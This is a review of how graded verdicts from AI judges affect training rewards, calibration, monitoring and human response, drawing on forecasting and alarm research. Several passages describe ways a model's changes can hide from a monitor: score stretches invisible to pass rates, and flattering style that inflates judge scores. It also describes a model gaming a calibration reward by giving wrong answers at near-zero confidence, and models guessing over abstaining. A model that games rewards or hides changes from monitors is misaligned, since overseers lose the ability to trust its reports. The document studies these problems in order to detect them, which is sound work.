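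Suppose 30 of 100 chatbot answers could reasonably be called either toxic or not toxic. When forced to choose, people call all 30 "not toxic". Judge A gets the 70 clear answers right and would accept either label for the other 30, but picks "toxic" for them when forced to choose. Judge B gets 10 of the clear answers wrong and picks "not toxic" for all 30 unclear ones. Judge A agrees with people on 70 answers and judge B on 90, so a developer who picks the judge that agrees with people more often chooses B, although A made no mistakes.

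Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for every label they consider reasonable. When there are only two labels, raters can express this through a third option, "maybe", if the instructions reserve it for items where both labels are defensible. Judge A would then agree with people on all 100 answers. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices generally don't contain enough information to recover which labels raters would have accepted, even if the raters never make mistakes. In their simulations, one rating per item with a "maybe" option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item without it.

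The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with the paper's new method. The size of the loss depends on how many items are unclear and on whether people and judges tend toward different ratings.

This supports a third option, "maybe", but not a longer scale of truth or toxicity. "Maybe" here means that both labels are defensible. Raters who use it to mean that the answer is half toxic, or that they are unsure, would bring back the ambiguity of "half true".

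### Graded verdicts as training rewards

Developers also use judges' verdicts as rewards when they train other models, and finer grades help here because they make ties less likely. In a common method called GRPO, the model being trained writes several answers to each question, and the training favours those that score above the group's average. It cannot favour one answer over another with the same score. If six of eight answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 possible pairs are ties. If all eight score the same, the model learns nothing from the question.

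*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared true-or-false verdicts with whole-number ratings from 0 to 10. A judge checked each answer against one criterion at a time, and the weighted results became the reward. The researchers trained two small models on medical and scientific questions with each of two judges. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of model, judge and subject.

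Training with ratings gave the better test score in 10 of 16 comparisons. Alone, that is weak evidence, since 16 coin tosses produce ten or more heads about 23% of the time. But with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons, which would happen by chance only about 4% of the time if the comparisons were independent. With the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B, they did better in only three of eight. So the extra grades seem to help only when the judge is good enough to use them. The gains were mostly small. In one of the largest, a model's score on a test of research questions rose from 0.557 to 0.589.

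Zhang and colleagues also had each judge repeat its verdicts five times. Ratings were more repeatable than true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight combinations, but the measure gives ratings partial credit. A 7 followed by an 8 counts as 90% agreement, while "true" followed by "false" counts as none. A judge that picked ratings from 0 to 10 at random would score about 64%, compared with 50% for one that picked true or false at random. The comparison therefore shows only that the judges' ratings usually moved by a small part of the scale, not that the judges were steadier when they gave ratings.

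Ratings were not consistently more accurate than binary verdicts. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy against the verdicts of three stronger models, using the majority vote for true-or-false verdicts and the average for ratings. Ratings made Qwen2.5-3B more accurate in three of four combinations and GPT-OSS-20B less accurate in all four. Yet GPT-OSS-20B was more useful for training when it gave ratings than when it gave binary verdicts. A possible explanation is that training averages over thousands of verdicts, so small errors in individual ratings can cancel out, which does not help an overseer who has to act on a single rating.

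The judges also explained each verdict in a short written critique. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked whether each critique supported its verdict, and true-or-false verdicts did better than graded ones on this check in seven of eight combinations. A critique that names one missing requirement is enough to justify "false", but it doesn't explain why a rating is 6 rather than 8. This is a disadvantage of fine grades for an overseer who reads the critique to decide whether to trust the verdict.

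### Changes that pass rates hide

Someone also has to check that training is improving the model, often by watching the same verdicts that serve as rewards. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, works out what that person cannot detect. Cole assumes that each pass-or-fail verdict comes from comparing a score with a fixed pass mark, and that the person sees only the verdict.

Suppose the pass mark is 6 and the hidden scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 2. Training then changes the answers so that every score moves twice as far from the pass mark. An answer that would have scored 7 now scores 8, and a 4.5 becomes a 3. The mean rises to 8 and the standard deviation to 4. The weak answers are now much worse, but every pass-or-fail verdict stays the same because no score has crossed the pass mark.

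The pass rate can't reveal this because it depends only on how many standard deviations separate the pass mark from the mean:

(6 − 7) ÷ 2 = (6 − 8) ÷ 4 = −0.5

A single pass rate gives a monitor one equation with two unknowns, the mean and standard deviation of the hidden score. Adding more pass-or-fail criteria doesn't help, because each has its own hidden score that can also spread out around the cutoff. Even a complete record of which criteria each answer passed would look the same before and after.

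A third grade adds a second cutoff. If answers that score between 4 and 6 count as "partly met", the stretch becomes visible.

| Verdict | Before the stretch | After the stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Fully met (above 6) | 69% | 69% |
| Partly met (4 to 6) | 24% | 15% |
| Not met (below 4) | 7% | 16% |

The second cutoff provides a second equation, and the two equations together determine the mean and the standard deviation. Cole proves that if the scores are Gaussian and the cutoffs stay fixed, three grades are enough to rule out any stretch, and further grades add nothing for this purpose. Without the Gaussian assumption, scores can still change unnoticed within a grade. A longer scale would catch only some of those changes.

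One kind of change stays hidden on every scale. Cole assumes that the scores on different criteria all depend partly on an answer's overall quality:

score on a criterion = sensitivity × overall quality + other influences

If soundness has a sensitivity of 0.8 and clarity 0.4, a one-point rise in overall quality raises the soundness score by 0.8 and the clarity score by 0.4. A confident, flattering style might fool the judge into adding the same amounts. The scores would then match those of a model that had really improved, so no number of grades could separate the two cases, and neither could a continuous score. Cole constructed an example in which two models had identical grades on seven criteria but their estimated accuracy differed by 18 percentage points. Detecting a rise caused by style takes outside evidence, such as questions with known answers or a second, independent judge.

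Cole tested the argument on real verdicts by training a small model on mathematics and science questions while a larger one graded its answers 0, 0.5 or 1 on seven criteria. Cole then fitted the Gaussian model to these grades and stretched the scores for one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5. Pass-or-fail verdicts did not change in any of the 14 cases, as the algebra requires. With three grades and 1,024 answers, a statistical test detected the stretch at least 96.5% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. These detection rates are upper limits, because the test used the exact grade distributions with and without the stretch, which a real monitor would have to estimate.

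The assumptions held only partly. On mathematics and science, assuming a single overall quality predicted changes in the grades better than assuming no change, though the predictions were far from exact. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, it did worse than assuming no change. Cole suggests that medical tasks vary so much that a model improves on some criteria and not on others. The argument for a third grade does not depend on a single overall quality, so this result does not undermine it. But real improvement in medical answers may not appear as a lift across all criteria, and Cole draws no conclusions from the HealthBench results.

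The cutoffs also drifted during training, by more than sampling error could explain. A third grade exposes a stretch only if its cutoffs stay fixed. If the judge becomes stricter about what counts as "partly met", fewer answers get the middle grade even though the answers themselves haven't changed, and the monitor may raise a false alarm. A scale with more grades would have more cutoffs to keep steady.

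It is unclear how often ordinary training produces changes that verdicts cannot reveal. Cole searched the trained model's answers for such changes in four ways and found none. In ten further runs, Cole rewarded good presentation and penalised sound reasoning, and the grades changed in ways that a monitor could have noticed.

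## What makes a grade calibrated

Stated probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the claims turn out to be true. A strict version of this test requires the match to hold separately for every probability a forecaster uses, not just on average. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces this version to the statistician A. P. Dawid.

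"Probably true" contains no number, so its calibration can't be checked until someone assigns it a frequency. In the earlier example of 200 claims, 28 of the 40 graded "probably true" were true, so the grade is calibrated for an overseer who reads it as 70% but not for one who reads it as 90%. The 70% is an estimate from only 40 claims, with a typical sampling error of about 7 percentage points.

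Some grades describe how much of a claim is right rather than how likely it is to be true. Overseers can still link these grades to a frequency by counting how often careful checkers gave the same claims the same grade. For example, they might find that checkers agree with a judge's "half true" six times in ten and usually choose "mostly false" when they disagree.

### Calibration and resolution

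The invented judge that attached "80% confident" to all 100 of its verdicts was perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures didn't help overseers choose which verdicts to check. The figures lacked resolution, which is how well such figures separate right verdicts from wrong ones, or true claims from false ones.

The Brier score measures both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower is better. A claim given a 60% probability scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if it is true and 0.6² = 0.36 if it is false. If a share p of the claims with some grade are true, and the overseer reads that grade as a probability of p, the average score for the grade is p(1 − p).

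| Report | Grade | Claims | Share true | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | True | 80 | 95% | 3.8 |
| Graded | Probably true | 40 | 70% | 8.4 |
| Graded | Probably false | 40 | 35% | 9.1 |
| Graded | False | 40 | 5% | 1.9 |
| Binary | True | 120 | 87% | 13.9 |
| Binary | False | 80 | 20% | 12.8 |

Dividing by 200 gives a Brier score of 0.116 for the graded report and 0.133 for the binary one. Both reports are perfectly calibrated, because the overseer reads every label as its observed frequency. The whole difference is in resolution, which a standard breakdown of the score separates out:

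Brier score = calibration error + base uncertainty − resolution

Base uncertainty is the score of someone who knows only that 60% of the claims are true. Here it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Resolution is the average squared distance between each grade's frequency and that 60%. It is 0.124 for the four grades and 0.107 for the two.

Misreading the grades adds calibration error and can cancel the gain from using them. If an overseer misread both middle grades by 21 percentage points, for example by taking "probably true" to mean 91% and "probably false" to mean 14%, the graded report would score no better than a correctly read binary one.

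Researchers often measure the two qualities separately. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of answers grouped by stated confidence. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC can also measure how well grades separate true claims from false ones. On the 200 claims, counting ties as half, it is 0.90 for the graded report and 0.83 for the binary one.

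Language models are often well calibrated but have mediocre resolution. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example of a well-calibrated model whose error rate can be cut from 25% to 5% only by discarding more than half of its valid answers. An overseer who accepted only that model's most confident verdicts would still have to check many other correct verdicts by hand.

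### How many grades carry information

The best evidence on how much accuracy coarse grades lose comes from human forecasters. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. The 380 questions had yes-or-no answers, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Forecasters gave percentages, which the researchers rounded to the midpoints of seven, three or two equal ranges. With two ranges, every forecast became 25% or 75%. The table shows how much this rounding worsened the average Brier score.

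| Forecasters | Seven grades | Three grades | Two grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |
| Everyone | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Their large percentage losses from rounding partly reflect how small their errors were before rounding. A forecast of 95% for something that happens has a squared error of 0.0025, and rounding it to 75% makes the error 25 times as large. Their median losses were lower, at 10%, 55% and 142%.

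For most people, going from two grades to three recovered more than half of the lost accuracy, and seven grades recovered nearly all of it. Friedman and colleagues also estimated the smallest number of grades at which rounding no longer detectably reduced accuracy. It averaged 6.1 across questions and 11.3 across superforecasters. In one of their statistical models, it was below four for an ordinary forecaster of average skill. These numbers depend on the amount of data as well as on skill, since small losses are easier to detect in a larger sample. But one hour of training in probability and working in a team both raised the number, while education and numeracy made no detectable difference.

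If AI judges are similar to human forecasters, the right number of grades depends on how good the judge is. That fits the training experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which a 0–10 scale helped consistently only with the stronger judge. Coarse grades can even help at the ends of the scale, where overconfidence does the most damage. When researchers rounded ordinary forecasters' most extreme forecasts to seven grades, the average score got worse but the median score improved slightly.

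The study has two limits as evidence about verdicts. First, rounding forecasts to the midpoint of a range can harm calibration as well as resolution, although the researchers report that their findings held when they rounded to the average forecast in each range instead. Second, everyone forecast in percentages rather than choosing between two, three or seven labels, so the study measures the loss from rounding, not how people or AI judges would behave on a shorter scale.

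### Words that people read differently

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%, but wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". As Friedman and colleagues recount, the general who drafted the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, had met the same problem a decade earlier. A 1951 intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but when he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they meant, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%. He responded by giving each term an official range of probabilities. US intelligence agencies now have a list of seven such ranges.

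Readers don't always interpret terms according to their official definitions. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested how people interpreted sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which then defined "very likely" as a probability above 90%. Readers typically took the phrase to mean a much lower probability. Printing the numerical range beside the words brought interpretations closer to the definition.

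A short verbal scale may still work. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes that people assign widely varying numbers to the same word, but that "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" have consistent enough meanings across studies to serve as a standard scale.

An AI judge can also use words like "likely" differently from the people who read its reports. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled the numbers that people attach to 115 such expressions, with an average of 336 ratings per expression. They then asked language models to include these kinds of expressions in their answers and tested whether the human values predicted which answers were right. The values did better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and subject. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-4o on school mathematics, where they did slightly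 worse than chance because wrong answers tended to come with more confident expressions.

Duan and colleagues then gave each expression a new value for each model, choosing the values that best predicted whether answers containing it were correct. In the same way, "probably true" would be read as 70% if 70% of such claims were true. For rare expressions, they drew on others with similar meanings. The new values predicted errors about as well as methods that need several answers to the same question. But an overseer who sees only the words will still give them their everyday meaning, so a judge's designers would need to show the fitted numbers as well.

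The fitted values could also become outdated. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model's hedges may reflect a learned communication style rather than its uncertainty. If an update made a judge more polite, it might write "I believe" more often with no change in its accuracy.

### What models know and what readers think they know

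Readers also infer confidence from text that was never meant to convey it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They then calculated the model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which participants never saw, and compared it with the participants' estimates.

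| Model and questions | AUC, model's confidence | AUC, readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models could tell their right answers from their wrong ones fairly well, but readers could hardly do so. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy.

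In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. Readers were more confident in an answer when the wording was surer. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. An overseer may therefore trust a "probably false" with three paragraphs of reasoning more than the same grade on its own, regardless of how good the reasoning is.

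Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Readers' estimates for these responses were better calibrated and better at picking out errors. So three levels of wording can give useful information to people who know little about the subject, when the wording matches the model's confidence. The study didn't compare three levels with two, so it doesn't show that three are better than two. It also reused existing responses instead of testing the matched wording on new readers, and the models are now old.

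The internal signal may be worth passing on because models' stated confidence tends to be worse. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* summarises a review by Steyvers and Peters, which found that stated confidence was less reliable and more prone to overconfidence than the confidence researchers can recover from a model's word probabilities.

### Why a judge may avoid "unsure"

An "unsure" grade can be informative only if the judge uses it, and common ways of scoring language models discourage that. Suppose a developer awards 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has an estimated 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is always the better strategy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the work by Kalai and colleagues, reports that nine of ten popular tests used right-or-wrong scoring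 and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

Scoring by accuracy alone affects which models look best. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5 mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, yet Kalai and colleagues point out that o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy.

The remedy is to penalise wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, "unsure" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), a model that is right with probability p can expect

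p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3. (The 2025 version misprints it as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%.) At 80% confidence, answering is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70% it is worth −0.2, and the model should abstain.

For a judge choosing between "true" and "false", the penalty for an error has to be greater than 1 point to give the judge a reason to answer "unsure". The judge's preferred verdict is at least 50% likely by its own estimate, so with a penalty of 1 or less, answering "unsure" never raises its expected score.

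Kalai and colleagues tested whether models respond to stated penalties for wrong answers. They gave four leading models of late 2025 the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with the scoring in the instructions. The models abstained more as the penalty rose. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score was 0.18, compared with 0.05 when the researchers applied the same penalty to answers it gave without being told the scoring. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models would have done better by abstaining every time. Their scores were negative because they still overestimated how often they were right.

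Developers can build the penalty into training instead. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" substantially reduced wrong answers without much loss of performance, especially in larger models. But a fixed penalty trains the model for only one threshold, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out. An overseer for whom errors are very harmful needs a judge that abstains below 95% confidence, while another may accept 60%. The paper's method trains a single model to follow whatever threshold the instructions give.

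A judge that reports a probability avoids the problem, since each overseer can then choose a threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honest reports. If the judge assigns a claim a 70% probability of being true and reports 70%, its expected score is 0.21. Reporting 100% would raise that to 0.30, and reporting 50% would raise it to 0.25.

A model that chooses its own answers and is rewarded only for calibration can learn to give wrong answers with almost no confidence, which is nearly perfect calibration. In an experiment from *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a model answered 9% of questions correctly before training and was heavily overconfident. After training with only a logarithmic score, which resembles the Brier score but penalizes confident errors more, it got every question wrong and had a calibration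 error of 0.005. Because no answers were correct, that error equals its average confidence, 0.5%. Training with the Brier score alone also reduced accuracy to zero.

This trick would be harmless for a true-or-false claim, because "false, 0% confident" means "true". But it would ruin a judge that has to supply the correct figure or name the missing context, so that judge's reward must also depend on correctness.

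### Mapping a judge's scores to human ones

Overseers who cannot retrain a judge can still correct its scores. They collect a small sample of items that both people and the judge have scored, work out how the two sets of scores relate, and convert the judge's later scores accordingly. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared many ways of doing this, using four AI judges and five collections of AI-written text that people had rated from 1 to 5.

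The method that did best overall, quantile matching, is an old one from educational testing. It converts each of the judge's scores to the human score at the same position in the ranking:

new score = F_H⁻¹(F_J(judge's score))

F_J is the share of items the judge gave that score or lower, and F_H⁻¹ finds the lowest human score that covers that share. Suppose people gave 10% of items in the labelled sample a 1, 20% a 2, 40% a 3, 20% a 4 and 10% a 5, while a more generous judge never gave a 1.

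| Judge's score | Share with this score | Share at or below it | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | 2 |
| 4 | 40% | 70% | 3 |
| 5 | 30% | 100% | 5 |

The conversion removes most of the inflation from the judge's scores. However, people divided the top 30% of items between 4 and 5, while the judge gave them all a 5, so no conversion of the scores alone can separate those items.

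Across the collections, quantile matching reduced the typical gap between the judge's score and the human one from about 0.77 points to 0.53, and raised the share of exact matches from 42% to 55%. The correlation between the judges' and people's rankings of items stayed at 0.494. In Brier score terms, a conversion like this can reduce calibration error but cannot add resolution.

The labelled sample can be fairly small. With 200 examples, a method's error was about 5–6% above the lowest it reached at any point, and with 100 it was about 9% above. Conversion also narrowed the gap in error between cheaper and more expensive judges. Averaged over the methods, the difference between OpenAI's small GPT-OSS-20B and its much larger GPT-5 shrank to 0.023 points.

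Every method failed on one collection, BiGGen Bench, which covers nine abilities and has a separate scoring guide for each item. A 4 for planning and a 4 for safety may need different corrections, and a single conversion can only average them. Subasic and colleagues therefore recommend a separate conversion for each criterion. To follow that advice, an overseer whose judge checks both statistics and quotations would need a labelled sample of each.

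Quantile matching also does not tie a grade to an observed frequency, although its results may look as if it does. It makes each score as common among the judge's grades as among the human ones, but the same items need not receive it. A judge that scored items at random could match the human distribution exactly, and the items it marked 5 would still have an average human rating of 3.0 in the example above. With a rank correlation of only about 0.5, an overseer should expect many converted 5s to be items that people rated lower. Counting how people rated the items that received a 5 would show how many, and the overseer should be shown that figure.

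A conversion can also stop working when the material changes. Shin and Sala (2026) argue in *VoirDire* that AI judges share a bias toward longer, better formatted or more fluent text, which may not be visible from their scores alone, as in Cole's argument about style. Suppose a judge gives a 4 both to good short answers and to mediocre long ones. If the labelled sample contains mostly short answers, the overseer will conclude that a 4 reliably indicates a good answer, which will stop being true once human or AI writers begin to pad their answers.

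Shin and Sala look for such preferences by changing an item's style while trying to keep its content the same, and measuring how much the scores from a panel of judges change. They then give less weight to scoring patterns that respond to style. This reduced the error on numerical ratings by up to 27% compared with the best existing way of combining judges. The gain was much smaller on LIAR2, a collection of fact-checked political statements, where accuracy rose from 67.8% to 68.6%.

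## Binary and multi-stage alarms

A calibrated grade helps only if the overseer acts on it correctly. Psychologists have tested this most directly with warning systems, which alert people in control rooms or cockpits to possible problems. A binary alarm has two signals, such as a green light and a red one. A likelihood alarm has three or more, each standing for a different probability of danger. Experimenters can connect both kinds to the same simulated detector and see what the extra levels change.

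### Why operators ignore alarms

An alarm goes off when a measurement crosses a threshold. Designers usually set the threshold low, because missing a real danger seems worse than raising a false alarm. If danger is rare, most alarms are then false, even when the detector is good. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) describes an airport aid that recognises 95% of threats and clears 95% of harmless luggage. If one bag in 100 contains a threat, 10,000 bags will set off 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of the alarms are true.

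Operators who learn that many alarms are false often respond late or stop responding, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Others respond to roughly the share of alarms they expect to be true, which is called probability matching. *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays* (Clark and Bustamante, 2008) gives the example of someone who knows that 80% of alarms are true and acknowledges about four in five. If the operator cannot tell which alarms are false, responding to every alarm is right 80% of the time, but skipping one in five at random is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). People match less when more of the alarms are true. In one of four experiments by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, the share of participants who responded to nearly every alarm rose from 8% to 90% as the share of true alarms rose from 50% to 90%.

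In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed likelihood alarms, which would show how likely a danger was so that operators could respond at once to probable dangers and leave doubtful ones until they had time. Their experiment had only four participants. Wickens and Colcombe write in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that the likelihood alarm improved how people handled alerts when their other task was difficult, but did not improve their performance on that task.

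### One detector, four alarms

Several later experiments at the Technical University of Berlin used the same simulated chemical plant. Participants work out how much of each chemical to order. Meanwhile, a quality check tests a container of the finished product every few seconds, and a light shows the result. Participants decide whether to click "repair", usually based only on the light. They earn 1.5 points for a correct order and lose 2 for repairing a good container or letting a faulty one through.

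Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk describe a version with four lights in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*. Their percentages imply roughly these counts per 100 containers.

| Light | Message about the product's molecular weight | Containers | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Too high | 16 | 14 |
| Amber | Probably too high | 18 | 9 |
| Yellow | Potentially too high | 34 | 6 |
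| Green | OK | 32 | 1 |

Merging some of the lights gives three simpler alarms:

- A lenient binary alarm shows red for everything except green. It sounds 68 times, and 43% of its alarms are true.
- A three-level alarm keeps the original red but merges amber and yellow into a single warning, which is true 29% of the time.
- A strict binary alarm shows red for the original red and amber, and green for the rest. It sounds 34 times, and about two thirds of its alarms are true.

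Researchers measure how well a detector separates faulty containers from good ones by its sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faulty containers that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good ones that do. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A detector that performs at chance has a d′ of 0.

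The lenient alarm catches 29 of the 30 faulty containers but also sounds for 39 of the 70 good ones, so its d′ is 1.83 − 0.14, or about 1.7. The strict alarm catches 23 faulty containers and sounds for 11 good ones, so its d′ is 0.73 + 1.01, also about 1.7. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, without changing how well the detector distinguishes faulty containers from good ones. Applying the same formula to the operator's final decisions gives the joint sensitivity of the operator and the alarm.

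### Different responses to different levels

In a 2014 experiment with 60 participants, Wiczorek and Manzey compared the lenient binary alarm with the three-level one. As Wiczorek and colleagues summarise the results, the binary group responded to about 70% of alarms, while the three-level group responded to 99% of red alarms and only 31% of warnings. The three-level group ignored more alerts in total (53% against about 30%), but most of the alerts they ignored were false. They also made fewer wrong decisions and completed more orders.

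Half the participants in each group could also open a picture that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. People with the binary alarm checked 92% of alarms. People with three levels checked 92% of warnings but only 37% of red alarms, and accepted the rest. With the picture available, both groups made equally few errors, but the three-level group again completed more orders. This supports the argument that grades help overseers choose what to check, although here the grades saved time rather than improving accuracy. The picture was also easy to read and settled the question, which a source document often doesn't.

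Clark and Bustamante found a similar advantage in a flight simulation, where 40 students monitored engine warnings while steering and managing fuel. Engine faults were either rare (10%) or very common (90%). Likelihood alarms improved students' decisions about which warnings to acknowledge, especially when faults were rare, which is when binary alarms are most often false.

In *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator* (Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues, 2012), 60 students controlled a simulated water system while watching for two kinds of reactor fault. Half of the two-state alarms were true. The three-state system split its alerts into "Alarm", true 90% of the time, and "Warning", true 10%. Students who acknowledged an alert could see the plant's indicators and diagnose the fault. The table gives their sensitivity on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

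| Task | Two-state alarm | Three-state alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which alerts to acknowledge, first fault | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Diagnosing the first fault | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Diagnosing the second fault | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The design almost guaranteed the large difference in the top row. Nothing distinguished a true two-state alarm from a false one, so participants could only guess, whereas anyone who acknowledged "Alarm" and ignored "Warning" would be right nine times in ten. The smaller differences in diagnosis are better evidence, because the students also had the indicators for that task. The second fault's indicators were sometimes misleading, and the alarm level helped make up for that.

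But with the extra level, students tended to ignore warnings, so they looked at the plant's indicators less often. When the first fault had a three-state alarm and the second a two-state one, students often failed to confirm whether the first fault had occurred, which made the second harder to recognise. An editor who skips every "probably true" claim could likewise miss facts that bear on other claims in the same article.

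### More levels or a better threshold

Wiczorek and colleagues tested whether a fourth level improves performance by giving each of 44 students the lenient binary alarm, the three-level alarm or the four-level alarm. Students made the most errors with the binary alarm and the fewest with the four-level alarm. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs, as the number of faulty containers they missed did not differ significantly between alarms.

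The responses to each light suggested another explanation. People with four levels responded to all 16 red alarms and 12 of the 18 amber warnings, but to only one of the 34 yellow ones. They treated yellow almost like green and amber more like red, so Wiczorek and colleagues suggested that they had in effect merged the four levels into two. If so, the benefit might come from the position of the middle threshold, and a binary alarm with its threshold there should work just as well.

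Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages*, tested this by adding the strict binary alarm as a fourth condition. They analysed 59 participants, about 15 for each alarm. Joint sensitivity was higher with the strict binary alarm than with any of the other three, and higher with the four-level alarm than with the lenient binary one. The three-level alarm did not differ significantly from the lenient binary or four-level alarms. People also missed the fewest faulty containers with the strict alarm, even though that alarm itself misses more of them than any other.

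The counts in the first table show how this can happen. In the earlier experiment, people with the lenient alarm responded to only 38 of its 68 alarms. They could not tell true alarms from false ones, so on average they would have missed about 14 of the 30 faulty containers. The strict alarm fails to flag seven, but everyone who used it followed it every time, so they missed only about seven.

The same counts also show how much there was to gain from extra levels.

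| Alarm | Errors from responding to every alert | Fewest errors possible |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient binary | 40 | 30 |
| Three levels | 40 | 18 |
| Four levels | 40 | 18 |
| Strict binary | 18 | 18 |

With the lenient binary alarm, the best policy under these payoffs was never to repair anything, since most alarms were false and both kinds of error carried the same penalty. Ignoring its alarms was therefore reasonable. With any of the other three alarms, an operator who always responded optimally would still make about 18 errors per 100 containers. Since nobody could check a container and everyone faced the same penalties, the extra levels could not improve on a well-placed binary threshold and only gave people more ways to respond badly.

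Merging the levels was also close to the best response. Only 18% of yellow warnings were true, which is a good reason to ignore them, and amber warnings were true half the time, so operators would do equally well on average whether or not they responded. Zirk and colleagues interpret the merging as a way to reduce complexity, but an operator with unlimited attention might have done the same, so it is not clear evidence that four levels overloaded people.

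A strict threshold would be worse if missed faults were much more harmful than needless repairs. Suppose a miss does five times as much harm. The total harm is then 7 × 5 + 11 = 46 for an operator who follows every strict alarm and 1 × 5 + 39 = 44 for one who follows every lenient alarm. The lenient alarm's advantage grows as misses become more harmful, provided that people follow it. Zirk and colleagues also doubt that designers would install an alarm that misses more dangers, since they could be held responsible for those it missed. They recommend four levels as a compromise.

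Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *The more the better*, compared alarms with three, four and five levels in a study of 48 participants. People made a higher share of correct decisions with four or five levels than with three, but did no better with five than with four. The study didn't include a binary alarm, so it can't show whether a binary alarm with a better threshold would have had the same effect.

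### Operators who can see for themselves

In most of the Berlin conditions, participants had only the alarm to judge by. An overseer of an AI judge can usually also read the claim being judged. Results were less favourable to extra alarm levels in experiments where people could examine the case themselves.

Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots steer with one hand while watching a small traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. Two experiments, with 12 pilots each, compared a binary alert with one that added a middle level for close calls. In the first, the extra level did not change how accurately pilots detected conflicts, but their steering error was about 7% larger with it. In the second, pilots were less accurate with the extra level when steering was difficult, whereas Sorkin and colleagues had found a benefit under that kind of workload. The results may differ because only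 about half of the middle alerts were for real conflicts, roughly the same share as among all aircraft. Pilots could therefore infer from a middle alert that the case was hard to judge, but not whether a conflict was more or less likely than usual.

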